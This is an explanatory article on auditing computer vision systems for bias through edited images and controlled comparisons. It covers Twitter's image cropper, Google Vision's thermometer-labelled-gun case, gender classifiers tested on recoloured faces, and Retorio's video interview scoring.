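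*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) later separated two of the properties that ZDNet's category combines. It tested Twitter's cropper on pairs of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, sorting the people by both the lightness of their skin and its hue, from red to yellow. The cropper favoured light skin over dark by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.0001). Hue also made a difference. The cropper favoured people with light, reddish skin most and people with dark, yellowish skin least. This agrees with Kulynych's finding on lighter and warmer skin, and it comes from photographs of real people. But the researchers sorted the portraits instead of editing them, so hair and facial structure could still have contributed.

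### Why the cropper might favour such faces

Twitter and several news outlets described the winning result in terms of beauty filters, the phone effects that smooth skin and slim faces. Chowdhury went further at the DEF CON hacker conference, where the company announced the winners, saying that people create such filters because of what they think is beautiful, "and that ends up training our models". Kulynych's results do not test that claim, because his search could reveal what raised the score but not how the network came to respond that way. Twitter had trained the network on records of where people looked. If the network simply responded to contrast, the search might have produced some of the same faces.

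Systems that learn from people's choices between pictures have a more direct link to human taste. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that tuning image generators to score well on learned human preferences makes the faces more attractive and less varied, and shifts them towards younger, female and lighter-skinned people. This shift is in much the same direction as in Kulynych's search, although the scores measure different things.

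### The emoji test

Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, avoided most of the problems with using faces by testing emoji instead. Many emoji of people and hands come in five skin colours, with almost no other differences in the artwork. He found that the cropper was more likely to keep the emoji with lighter skin. Twitter recognised his entry for its innovative approach.

Changing an emoji's skin tone is close to the ideal attribute edit. A raised hand in light brown and the same hand in dark brown have the same outline, size and position in the frame, and there is no smile, beard or tie that could also differ. The edit doesn't involve a generator that might change other features, and it doesn't need a coder to judge what changed. Some designs of whole people vary the hair colour along with the skin, but testers can avoid this by using hands.

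Contrast could still explain the result, as it could in every test of skin colour, so the tester has to try both white and black backgrounds. If the lighter hand won on both, contrast with the background could not be the whole explanation. Contrast within the drawing, between the skin and the outline or the eyes, could still matter.

Emoji are easy to compare because they are simple, but that simplicity limits their use as evidence about photographs. An emoji has flat colour and hard edges, without the shadows and texture of a real face. The network learned mostly from photographs, so its response to a drawing may have little to do with how it treats a photograph of a group of friends. Testing hundreds of different emoji would not help much, because the same five colours would appear each time. Di Cicco's result suggests that colour alone, with no difference in facial structure, could bias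 the cropper's choice, but it does not establish how much of the 54 per cent preference for white celebrities came from colour.

### The other winners

HALT AI, a company, came second by showing that the cropper sometimes cut out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, the founder of the technology advocacy group Taraaz, came third by showing that the cropper regularly centred on the English in memes that used both English and Arabic. Testers can use text much like emoji in a paired test, because they can keep the meaning, size and colour of the words the same, though the shapes of the letters will differ and the length of the line may too.

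Verő's *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* similarly tested the cropper on photographs of rooms and household objects from Dollar Street, a collection that records each household's income. The cropper favoured cheap rooms over expensive ones, but expensive objects over cheap ones. A reaction to something like clutter or shine would explain this split more easily than a response to wealth, because such features can accompany low income in pictures of rooms and high income in pictures of objects.

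The remaining prize went to an anonymous entrant, who showed that almost invisible pixels could change what the cropper favoured, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. In tests that rely on edited pictures, an editing tool or generator can leave faint traces that no human coder would notice, and a tester could then attribute their effect to a visible change such as lighter skin or a slimmer face. A useful control is to pass the picture through the same tool without asking for any visible change, and measure how much the score changes.

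## Google Vision: the thermometer labelled a gun

More than a year before di Cicco tested emoji hands, a similar edit to a photograph of a real hand led Google to apologise. The system was Google Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for any picture a customer sends. Silva (2020) notes in *Visão computacional e racismo algorítmico* that anyone could also try it on a public web page. Silva's survey of racist errors in computer vision predates the thermometer case, but it includes a February 2019 error in which Google Vision labelled Black people's hair as a wig.

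### Two photographs

Many of the infrared thermometers that became common in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic have a grip and a trigger like a pistol's, and the user points them at somebody's forehead. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, reported that Google Vision had applied the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" to a picture of a light-skinned person. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, describes the second picture only as "similar".

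Similar photographs of different people can still differ in ways that affect the label. One thermometer may be photographed from the side, where its barrel and trigger make it look like a pistol, and the other from the back, where the visible display makes "electronic device" the obvious label. A tight crop may cut out the patient's forehead, which would have made the object's purpose clear. The background matters too, because the ordinary photographs used to train a labeller may show more medical devices in clinics than in streets. The first comparison was therefore weak evidence about skin tone, but it was a reason to run a better test.

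### One photograph and an overlay

The better test, on 3 April 2020, used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Kayser-Bril reports in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* that Google Vision labelled the original "gun", then labelled it "tool" after someone added a light overlay to the hand. The article's text doesn't give the confidence scores or name the person who made the overlay.

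The thermometer, grip, camera angle, crop and background were the same in both versions, so none of them can explain why the label changed. If the service was deterministic and Google did not change it between the two runs, the edit to the hand caused the change.

But an overlay changes more than skin tone. A partly transparent overlay mixes each pixel of the hand with a fixed colour:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × overlay value

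Here α is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Suppose the dark hand's brightness ranges from 60 in the creases to 100 on the knuckles, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An overlay of brightness 200 at opacity 0.5 changes that range to 130 to 150. This lightens the hand but halves the difference between creases and knuckles, from 40 to 20. A real hand that reflected 1.75 times as much light would range from about 105 to 175, a wider range than the original. The overlay therefore produces a hand with less contrast than either real one, and a solid overlay would erase the creases.

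The overlay also changes the contrast at the edges. If the thermometer has a value of 230, it differs from the average of the dark hand by 150 but from that of the overlaid hand by only 90. Against a dark wall with a value of 50, the overlay raises the hand's own contrast from 30 to 90. The thermometer's pistol-like outline may have been clearer against the dark hand. If so, the service could have responded to the outline without having learned any association between dark skin and guns.

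A few more edits to the same photograph could have separated these explanations.

| Control | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay in the dark hand's own average colour | "Gun" disappears | Flattening the texture is enough, with no change in average skin tone |
| Green overlay, as light as the original one | "Gun" disappears | A realistic skin colour is unnecessary, and lightness, contrast or flattening is enough |
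| Unedited dark hand, thermometer darkened from 230 to 170 | "Gun" disappears | Lower contrast between hand and thermometer is enough |
| Dark overlay on a light-skinned hand | "Gun" appears | Flattening is unlikely to be the whole cause, since both overlays flatten the hand |

The third control is informative only if the "gun" label disappears. Most guns are dark, so darkening the thermometer might make it look more like one. If the label remains, that resemblance could be the reason.

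Kayser-Bril later tried dark overlays on cartoon characters. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, he reports that darkening their skin was enough, in most cases, for Google Vision to label them as animals instead of humans. This makes it less likely that the thermometer result was peculiar to one photograph. But he doesn't say how many characters he tried, and drawings have the same limits here as emoji.

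These controls would not show how often the effect occurs, because even a hundred overlays on one photograph test only one hand. A tester would need photographs of many hands holding several models of thermometer. Labelling them would be quick. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, cite a study in which Google's service labelled 1,818 images in under five minutes. Three hundred hands in six versions each would make 1,800 images, although preparing the edits would take longer.

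Outsiders have run large audits of Google's image tools. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) sent 48,200 prompts to Google's search-by-image tool, which, according to Schwemmer and colleagues, shares its underlying technology with Google Vision. The tool returned 17,944 different answers, such as "old lady on beach". This audit was much larger than the overlay test, but it used portraits of different people collected from the internet, whereas the overlay test kept everything outside the hand the same.

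### Labels that appear and vanish

Google Vision gives outsiders more information than Twitter's previews did. According to Google's documentation page *Image Labeling*, the service can choose from more than 10,000 labels and gives each one it returns a score for the model's confidence that the label is relevant. Schwemmer and colleagues found that these scores run from 0.5 to 1.0 and that an average picture received 5.3 labels. Labels that score below 0.5 do not appear, so a tester sees a handful of scores and nothing about the thousands of labels the service rejected.

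A small change can therefore replace one label with another. Suppose "gun" scores 0.52 on the original photograph and "tool" scores 0.49. The tester sees only "gun". If the overlay lowers "gun" to 0.48 and raises "tool" to 0.51, the tester sees only "tool", even though neither score moved by more than 0.04. As with the cropper, the tester can also miss a much larger change, because the "gun" label remains if an edit cuts its score from 0.95 to 0.60.

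The label's score on the original picture sets a minimum for the size of the change. If "gun" scored 0.90 before it vanished, its score must have fallen by more than 0.40, which is hard to dismiss as a near tie. If it scored 0.51, the fall may have been tiny. This assumes that the label vanished because its score fell below the 0.50 threshold. If the tester asked for only the top three labels, "gun" could also have dropped out because other labels overtook it.

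Because the service shows so few labels, its output can be biased even when every label is correct. For example, "tool" and "electronic device" are both correct labels for a thermometer. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore consider a service biased if, among pictures with the same content, it returns a label more often for one group than for another. In photographs of members of the US Congress and pictures the members had tweeted, they found that images of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men. By the same standard, Google Vision would be biased if it labelled thermometers "medical equipment" in light-skinned hands and "tool" in dark-skinned hands, even if it never labelled one a gun.

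### Google's reply

Tracy Frey, Google's director of product strategy and operations, told AlgorithmWatch that the result was "unacceptable". She said it was important to recognise its connection with racism, and that Google was "deeply sorry" for any harm. Google had investigated and found that the service mislabelled some objects as firearms, but did so "across a range of skin tones", with "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Frey said Google had adjusted the confidence scores to make firearm labels more accurate.

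A service can make mistakes on every skin tone and still make them far more often on some than on others. Suppose it calls a thermometer a gun in 6 per cent of pictures with dark-skinned hands and 2 per cent of those with light-skinned hands. An engineer who looks through the errors will find both kinds of hand and can truthfully report that the errors occur across a range of skin tones, even though the mistake is three times as common for dark-skinned hands.

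A labelling error can occur on images of light-skinned people and still depend on skin colour, as happened with Apple's photo software. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that her iPhone had labelled her children "Animal". But when he compared two versions of a cartoon image, the phone gave that label only to the version in which the characters had darker skin. Systems can also make different errors for different groups. VentureBeat's *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* describes a test of services from Google, Microsoft and IBM on self-portraits of people in face masks. The services mislabelled masks on both sexes, but were more likely to call them "duct tape" or a fashion accessory on women and a beard or facial hair on men.

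The strength of Google's statement that it found no evidence of systemic bias depends on how many images it tested, and the reply quoted by AlgorithmWatch gives no counts. With 100 pictures of each kind of hand, a difference between 6 per cent and 2 per cent would reach the 0.05 threshold in fewer than a third of tests. With 1,000 of each, it would do so almost every time. The overlay result doesn't settle the matter either. Kayser-Bril generalises from very few pictures when he writes that Google Vision "produces racist outcomes", and Google did not publish the evidence for its denial.

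BriefCam, whose video-analysis software police use in cities including Warsaw and Roubaix, told Kayser-Bril that its product could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. He replies that machine-learning systems find patterns their programmers never specified, and the overlay test supports his point. None of the vendors or cities he contacted had checked whether their systems gave the same output for all citizens.

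### What a higher threshold changes

Adjusting the scores reduces false alarms but may not make them equally common for dark and light hands. In his later article, Kayser-Bril says Google now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence score is very high. Suppose the scores for "gun" on pictures of thermometers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging 0.40 for dark hands and 0.35 for light ones.

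| Threshold for showing "gun" | False labels per 10,000 dark hands | False labels per 10,000 light hands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,587 | 668 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 13 | 2 | 5.8 |

The higher threshold prevents almost all the false labels, which benefits people with either skin tone. But the remaining errors fall even more heavily on dark-skinned people, because the gap between the average scores has not changed. A similar problem occurs in face matching. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* describes a study in which four algorithms needed a different threshold for each ethnic group to produce equal rates of false matches.

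A higher threshold also makes the service miss more real guns. This hardly matters for a service that sorts holiday pictures. Google went further after Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and stopped the app from using that label at all. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas eight years later. Hiding a label protects people from the insult, but the model may still make the same association internally, where outsiders can no longer detect it.

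Makers of security software can't hide the label "gun", because their products exist to find guns, and false alarms can do serious harm. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) records that a detector at a Baltimore high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and that the student was handcuffed and searched. The incident is not evidence about skin tone, because there is no comparison with the same bag in another student's hand.

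### After the service changed

Google changed the service within days of the overlay test. Kayser-Bril's captions date the results to before 6 April, and his first article, published on 7 April, already mentions the update. After that, a critic who reran the two pictures and got "tool" for both would have learned only about the new version. Nobody outside Google could add the missing controls or find out how often the old version had made the mistake. By contrast, outsiders could still test Twitter's cropper after it was withdrawn, because the company had published the code.

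Companies change hosted services for good reasons, often because of outside tests. Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* reports that Google had removed gender labels from the same service earlier in 2020, on the grounds that nobody can infer gender from appearance. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google had updated its detector for AI-generated images after the fact-checkers found that it wrongly or disputedly flagged five pictures shared by politicians. The detector had classed the pictures as made or edited with AI, but the people who posted them said they were not. Such corrections help users, but they also remove the version that critics tested.

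A tester should therefore assume that publishing a result will end the experiment, and should save the following beforehand:

- The exact image files, both original and edited, along with the overlay's colour, opacity and outline. A screenshot is not enough, because resizing or compressing a picture can move a score across the threshold.
- The service's complete response to each file, with every label and score, and the settings of the request, including any limit on the number of labels.
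- The date and time of each run, and the model version if the service reports one.
- A second run of the original after the edited version. If "gun" returns, an update between the first two runs is an unlikely explanation for its disappearance.
- Results for a fixed set of unrelated pictures, such as dogs and furniture, repeated every day. If their scores suddenly shift, the company has probably changed the model.
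- Results from someone else who has run the same files from another account.

The tester also needs to run the controls before publication. If the service is harming people, waiting lets that harm continue, but for a few hundred photographs the delay could be a day or two. After the company changes the service, the tester can run the saved files again to see whether the labels have improved. If the service no longer labels any of the thermometers "gun", photographs of real guns held in dark and light hands can help show whether skin colour still affects the score, because the service should still return the label for those.

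## Gender classifiers: changing skin colour and leaving the face alone

Two years before the thermometer test, researchers at IBM lightened and darkened the skin in hundreds of portraits without otherwise changing the faces. They wanted to explain a finding about gender classifiers, programs that label a face male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had tested three commercial classifiers on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. It grouped the people by whether their skin fell in the lighter or darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. The table gives the error rates from spring 2017, in per cent.

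| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Face++ classified darker-skinned men as accurately as lighter-skinned men, so dark skin did not make faces harder to classify in general. But it could still have biased the classifier towards "male", which would cause errors on darker-skinned women and none on darker-skinned men. If so, lightening the skin in a photo of a woman should shift the classifier's output towards "female".

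We can't tell from the error rates alone whether this happens, because the two groups of women differed in more than skin. The European portraits also tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin types. The classifiers got between 24 and 36 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could have been as high as 13 per cent, but that is still much lower than the rate for darker-skinned women. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hair, make-up and facial structure were not controlled for, and Buolamwini and Gebru warned that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or styles of dress that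 were rare in the training data.

### Recolouring the skin

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested Watson, IBM's own classifier, because, unlike the other two services, it returned a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). They assembled a close copy of the parliamentarians' collection. In August 2018 Watson misclassified 17.5 per cent of the dark-skinned women in it and 1.5 per cent of the light-skinned women. IBM's error rate for dark-skinned women had roughly halved in a year but was still 16 percentage points higher than its rate for light-skinned women.

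To recolour skin, the researchers described each pixel by its brightness and two numbers for its colour. The colour numbers hardly differed between light-skinned and dark-skinned people in these portraits, so the researchers only needed to change the brightness, which they did in two ways.

The quick way was to find the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shift it to a new value. If the most common value is 80 and the target is 150, every pixel gains 70. Two pixels at 60 and 100 become 130 and 170, still 40 apart, so the skin keeps more of its texture than it would under an overlay. The published steps do not limit the shift to skin pixels, so hair and background may have become lighter too.

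The slower method applied the whole spread of skin brightness from another person's portrait to the face, changing the picture as little as possible. The results looked more realistic, but each took up to a minute, so the researchers used only ten target portraits.

| Edit | Average score moved by 0.1 or less (per cent of women) | Mean change in score (95 per cent interval) | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
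| Dark-skinned women lightened, quick method | 86.6 | −0.013 to 0.015 | 5 of 212 became correct |
| Dark-skinned women lightened, slow method | 76.6 | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 of 212 became correct |
| Light-skinned women darkened, quick method | 96.3 | −0.010 to 0.001 | 0 of 296 became wrong |
| Light-skinned women darkened, slow method | 92.1 | −0.035 to 0.016 | 2 of 296 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect. That is fair for most of the women, but slightly too strong for the slow method, whose interval for lightened faces excludes zero. Nine women out of 212 is 4.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the 16-point gap. The true contribution could be smaller, because they do not report how many women lightening caused to be misclassified. It could be larger for the lightest versions, because they averaged each woman's score over all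 her lightened pictures.

The first column of results may understate the effect of changing skin colour. Watson gave most women a score very close to 0 or 1, and classifiers commonly produce such scores by using a logistic function to convert a number of any size into one between 0 and 1. If Watson did this, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 reflects as large an internal change as a fall from 0.60 to 0.22. The changed labels are better evidence that the effect was small in practice, because women whom Watson had confidently labelled male mostly kept that label however light their skin became.

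### Hair, lips and cheeks

Most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson misclassified had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues sorted all the women by hair length and found that Watson misclassified 25 per cent of dark-skinned women with short hair, against 8 per cent of those with long hair. The rates for light-skinned women were 10 and 0.5 per cent.

Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women, at 72 per cent against 46 per cent of the light-skinned women. Combined with the error rates by hair length, these shares imply an overall error rate of about 20 per cent for dark-skinned women and 5 per cent for light-skinned women. If the dark-skinned women had had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, their error rate would have been about 16 per cent, so hair length would account for roughly 4 points of the 15-point gap. This estimate is rough, partly because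 the published rates by hair length imply more errors than Watson's overall accuracy does.

The researchers doubted that they could change a hairstyle convincingly without altering the rest of the face, so they cropped the pictures to exclude hair. Watson's public service could not work from such tight crops, so the researchers trained new classifiers on the cropped pictures. One, built on facial measurements from Watson, misclassified 34 per cent of dark-skinned women and 19 per cent of light-skinned women. Another, built on a newer network, misclassified 18 and 2 per cent respectively with one setting, and 25 and 5 per cent with another.

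A large gap can therefore arise without any information about hair. This does not show that Watson made no use of hair, because a classifier that is only given images without hair has to rely on other features. Watson's images included hair, so it may have used both hair and those other features.

To find out what those other features might be, Muthukumar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier whose workings they could inspect, unlike Watson's. For each portrait, they searched for the smallest part of the picture that would produce the same label on its own. For women this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that make-up was partly responsible, because the training pictures showed celebrities. They also noted that the shape of lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of European and African descent, so a classifier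 trained mainly on women of European descent might fail on women of African descent.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from a different classifier, and the features that are enough for a correct label may not be the ones that cause errors. Adding lipstick to the misclassified portraits and running them through Watson would have been a more direct test.

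### Grids of generated faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated their faces, which let them vary hair as well as skin. They trained two gender classifiers of their own on public collections of photographs. Both did worst on dark-skinned women when tested on portraits of parliamentarians, as the commercial services had. The researchers then built their generated test set in stages:

1. People rated 5,000 randomly generated faces for skin tone, hair length, gender and other attributes. From these ratings the researchers worked out which direction in the generator's latent space changed each attribute.
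2. They removed the overlap between directions. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. If **h** is the direction for hair length and **g** the one for gender, the corrected direction is **h** − [(**h**·**g**)/(**g**·**g**)]**g**, which has no component along **g**. They corrected for the other attributes in the same way.
3. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
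4. Five people rated each face on each attribute, including how fake it looked. The researchers dropped unrealistic and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335.
5. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted each classifier's errors from the rated attributes.

The ratings also set the correct answer. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as male.

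On the parliamentarians' portraits, the errors seemed to come from the combination of dark skin and female gender. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all mattered. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, whatever their skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that people had mistaken the cause because hair length and skin tone were correlated in the photographs. An engineer relying on the photographs would add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the generated faces would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children.

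Muthukumar and colleagues' results suggest that hair length is less decisive. Watson did worse on dark-skinned women even among women with hair of similar length, and cropping the images did not remove the gap. The two teams tested different classifiers, so both could be right about their own. They also seem to have defined short hair differently. Muthukumar and colleagues classed 46 per cent of the light-skinned women as having short hair, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none in much the same portraits. The result of an analysis that adjusts for hair length therefore depends on how the researcher defines short hair.

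The generator also made changes that could have hidden an effect. It often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why longer hair did not cause more errors on men. When it turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, dark-skinned women would have been easier to label correctly, which could have masked any increase in errors caused by dark skin. Dropping faces of ambiguous gender may also have removed some of the hardest cases.

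### Why a small skin-tone effect does not clear a system

Members of the two teams worked at IBM and Amazon, which both sold face analysis. Both studies found evidence against skin tone as the cause of the errors, but neither result excuses them. Even if all nine corrections from the slow method count as an effect of skin tone, Watson would still have misclassified 13 per cent of the dark-skinned women after lightening.

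The disparity is the difference between the error rates of two groups, with all the features their members actually have, while the skin-tone effect is the change in errors when the same faces are given a different skin colour. The two are equal only if the groups match on everything else the classifier uses. Recolouring deliberately holds facial structure, hair and make-up constant, so it can't detect a disparity that comes from them. For Watson, lightening the skin removed roughly 4 points or less of the 16-point disparity and left 12 or more.

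Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, showed that training a classifier to pass an edit test can widen the gap between groups. They edited sex instead of skin tone, using a newer tool that follows written instructions. The tool still made many mistakes, and human checkers kept only 230 of 720 edited celebrity photographs. The classifiers predicted whether each person had blond hair. The gap in the table is the larger of two differences in error rate between the sexes, one among people with blond hair and one among people without.

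| Training | Labels that flip when sex is edited (per cent) | Gap between the sexes (points) | Labels that flip when hair length is edited (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 15.3 |
| Trained to give both versions the same answer | 2.5 | 51.0 | 20.4 |
| Also trained to rely less on hair length | 4.4 | 13.2 | 10.9 |

The second classifier nearly passed the edit test, yet it treated men and women less equally than the ordinary classifier did. The edits changed features such as beards and jawlines but were meant to leave hair length unchanged. Training discouraged the classifier from using the edited features, and it relied more on hair length instead. Since hair length differs between men and women in the photographs, the gap between them persisted.

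Jung and colleagues also proved a limit on this gap. If a classifier gives the same answer for every original image and its edited version, the gap can be no larger than the maximum average change in its predictions when only the correlated feature changes. If hair length were the only correlated feature, a classifier that used neither hair length nor the edited features would therefore have no gap, but testers seldom know whether they have found every correlated feature.

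The opposite can also happen. In smile recognition, one training method cut the gap from 7.7 points to 2.2, but edits to sex still flipped 16 per cent of the labels, down from 18 per cent. Equal error rates across groups don't show that a classifier ignores the attribute, so a tester who cares about both has to measure them separately.

### Newer editors and face systems

Later experiments on other systems give reasons for caution about generated faces. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) changed the lightness of skin pixel by pixel and tested models that score how appealing a picture is. The measured preference between lighter and darker skin was −0.211 on generated faces and +0.032 on real photographs, which is much smaller and in the opposite direction. The same comparison would be worth running on gender classifiers, because Balakrishnan and colleagues used only generated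 faces when they found that skin tone had a negligible effect.

Editing the whole face can reveal disparities that recolouring the skin misses. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, started from 100 generated faces and made six versions of each: Black, white and East Asian, male and female. They varied pose, lighting, age and expression, and tested whether three face recognition models could tell which pictures showed the same person. The models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. Human judges showed no such difference, so the generated pairs for those groups were probably not harder to match in any obvious way.

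This design captures facial structure along with skin tone, but it can't show which caused the errors. It also depends on how the generator depicts race. Liang and colleagues learned the directions for race and gender from faces they had labelled with an existing classifier. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this because a classifier's own biases could affect the edits.

*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) tested six face recognition systems on 11,821 pairs of generated pictures. Each pair showed a face before and after one edit, such as darker skin, a beard or sunglasses, and the system had to recognise both as the same person. Changes of skin tone caused no failures in Amazon's system and few in the others. A test that edited only skin tone would have missed that adding sunglasses made Amazon's system fail on 29 per cent of East Asian women and 24 per cent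 of East Asian men, compared with 4 per cent or less in the other six groups.

The skin-tone result is weak for East Asian women because the automatic checker was right only 47 per cent of the time about whether their skin had become lighter or darker. Unintended changes may affect the other results too. When Ramesh and colleagues stopped rejecting pairs in which something else had changed, failure rates rose for most combinations of edit and group. Even among the pairs that passed every check, a majority of human judges agreed with the checker only 63 per cent of the time. Testing Amazon's system on photographs of real people with and without sunglasses could show whether it fails East Asian people as often as it did on the generated images.

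## Video interview scoring: glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

In 2021 journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had a woman wear glasses and looked at how software judged her personality. Their investigation, "Objective or Biased", tested a product from the Munich company Retorio that scores people from short videos. Retorio lists several uses for it, including screening job applicants before an interview.

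The software gives each person five scores, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Psychologists call these traits the Big Five and usually measure them with questionnaires. Retorio's developers said their software calculated the scores from voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

Scores like these are more informative than a crop or a label, because a tester can see changes too small to alter the system's choice of crop or label. But a person's performance also varies from one video to the next, which can affect the score.

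### Live changes and edited recordings

According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide for journalists, the team made several hundred clips for two tests. In the first, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. In the second, video producers altered existing recordings of a larger and more diverse group of people. In both, the team aimed to change one factor at a time.

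Only the edited recordings keep the performance identical. An actress who repeats a script may speak a little faster or smile for longer in the second take. The change being tested may also alter how she performs. If she tilts her head in every take with glasses to stop them reflecting the lamp, more takes won't separate the effect of the tilt from the effect of the glasses.

Quartz describes all the tests as repeat interviews, including those with a new background. But Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* calls the bookshelf fake, which fits the broadcaster's account of edited recordings. The table combines the results from the two articles.

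| Change | Method | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| White actress puts on glasses | Live | Conscientiousness fell by nearly 10 points |
| Same actress wears a headscarf | Live | More open, more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf behind an Asian man | Edit | Much more conscientious, less neurotic |
| Black woman's video darkened | Edit | Four of five scores fell, and neuroticism rose |
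| Sound altered | Edit | Little effect |

The fall of nearly 10 points is the only figure in either article, and neither gives the scale or the actress's starting score. Bayerischer Rundfunk's guide adds only that the results sometimes differed considerably.

The headscarf result is ambiguous because Quartz describes the actress as taking off the glasses and then putting on the scarf. Suppose she scored 60 for conscientiousness with neither, 50 with glasses and 60 with the scarf. She would score higher in the scarf than in the glasses even though the scarf had no effect, so a tester has to compare each outfit with her plain appearance.

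### How much the scores vary when nothing changes

A tester needs to know how much the score varies between two takes without glasses before attributing a 10-point fall to them. Bayerischer Rundfunk's guide does not mention repeating a take with nothing changed. If this was not done, ordinary variation could explain some or all of the fall.

If the actress's scores vary from take to take with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two takes has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. Two takes in the same outfit will then score at least 10 points apart about 8 per cent of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the five scores vary independently.

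| Standard deviation between takes (points) | Chance that a given score differs by 10 or more (per cent) | Chance that at least one of the five does (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 33 |
| 6 | 24 | 74 |

The last column matters if someone looks at all five scores and reports the one that changed most. If the tester compares several outfits with a single plain take, an odd result in that take will distort every comparison. For example, if the plain take happened to score 6 points too high for conscientiousness, every outfit would seem to lower that score slightly.

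Ten takes with glasses and ten without would largely solve this. With the same standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8 points, so a 10-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance. The actress should alternate takes with and without glasses, because otherwise she might be fresh for one set and tired for the other.

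Existing collections of interviews could give a rough idea of the variation. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* introduces one, made for a 2025 competition, with 3,876 videos from 646 people, an average of six each. Running the videos through a scoring system would show how much one person's scores vary between them, although part of that variation would come from the person answering different questions.

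Readers can try a smaller version of this test with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima*, a public tool that shows how personality scores change when the user adjusts the lighting, puts on glasses or applies a filter. A careful user would first take several pictures without changing anything, as a baseline. The tool is not Retorio's software, so the results would show only that this kind of scoring can be unstable.

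A baseline matters less when the effect is very large. In another investigation, Bayerischer Rundfunk tested four commercial systems that rate how sexually suggestive an image is. Two of them gave a bare-chested male reporter a low score, then rated him very suggestive when he put on a black bra, although it covered more of his body. Small differences in his posture are unlikely to explain so large a change.

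### The bookshelf and the darkened video

The bookshelf result is better evidence of causation than the glasses result because the man's performance was the same in both versions. If the software gives the same file the same scores every time, which a tester can check by uploading it twice, then the edit changed his scores.

The edit did more than add books. Producers had to cut the man out of his original background, which can leave a visible edge around the hair, and a bookshelf may be darker than a plain wall. Replacing one plain wall with another by the same method would show whether cutting him out changes the scores by itself. A second control would scramble the bookshelf into patches of the same colours. If the scrambled version raised the conscientiousness score just as much, colour or texture would explain the effect without any association between books and diligence. Art had much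 the same effect as the bookshelf, so a general response to busy backgrounds is plausible.

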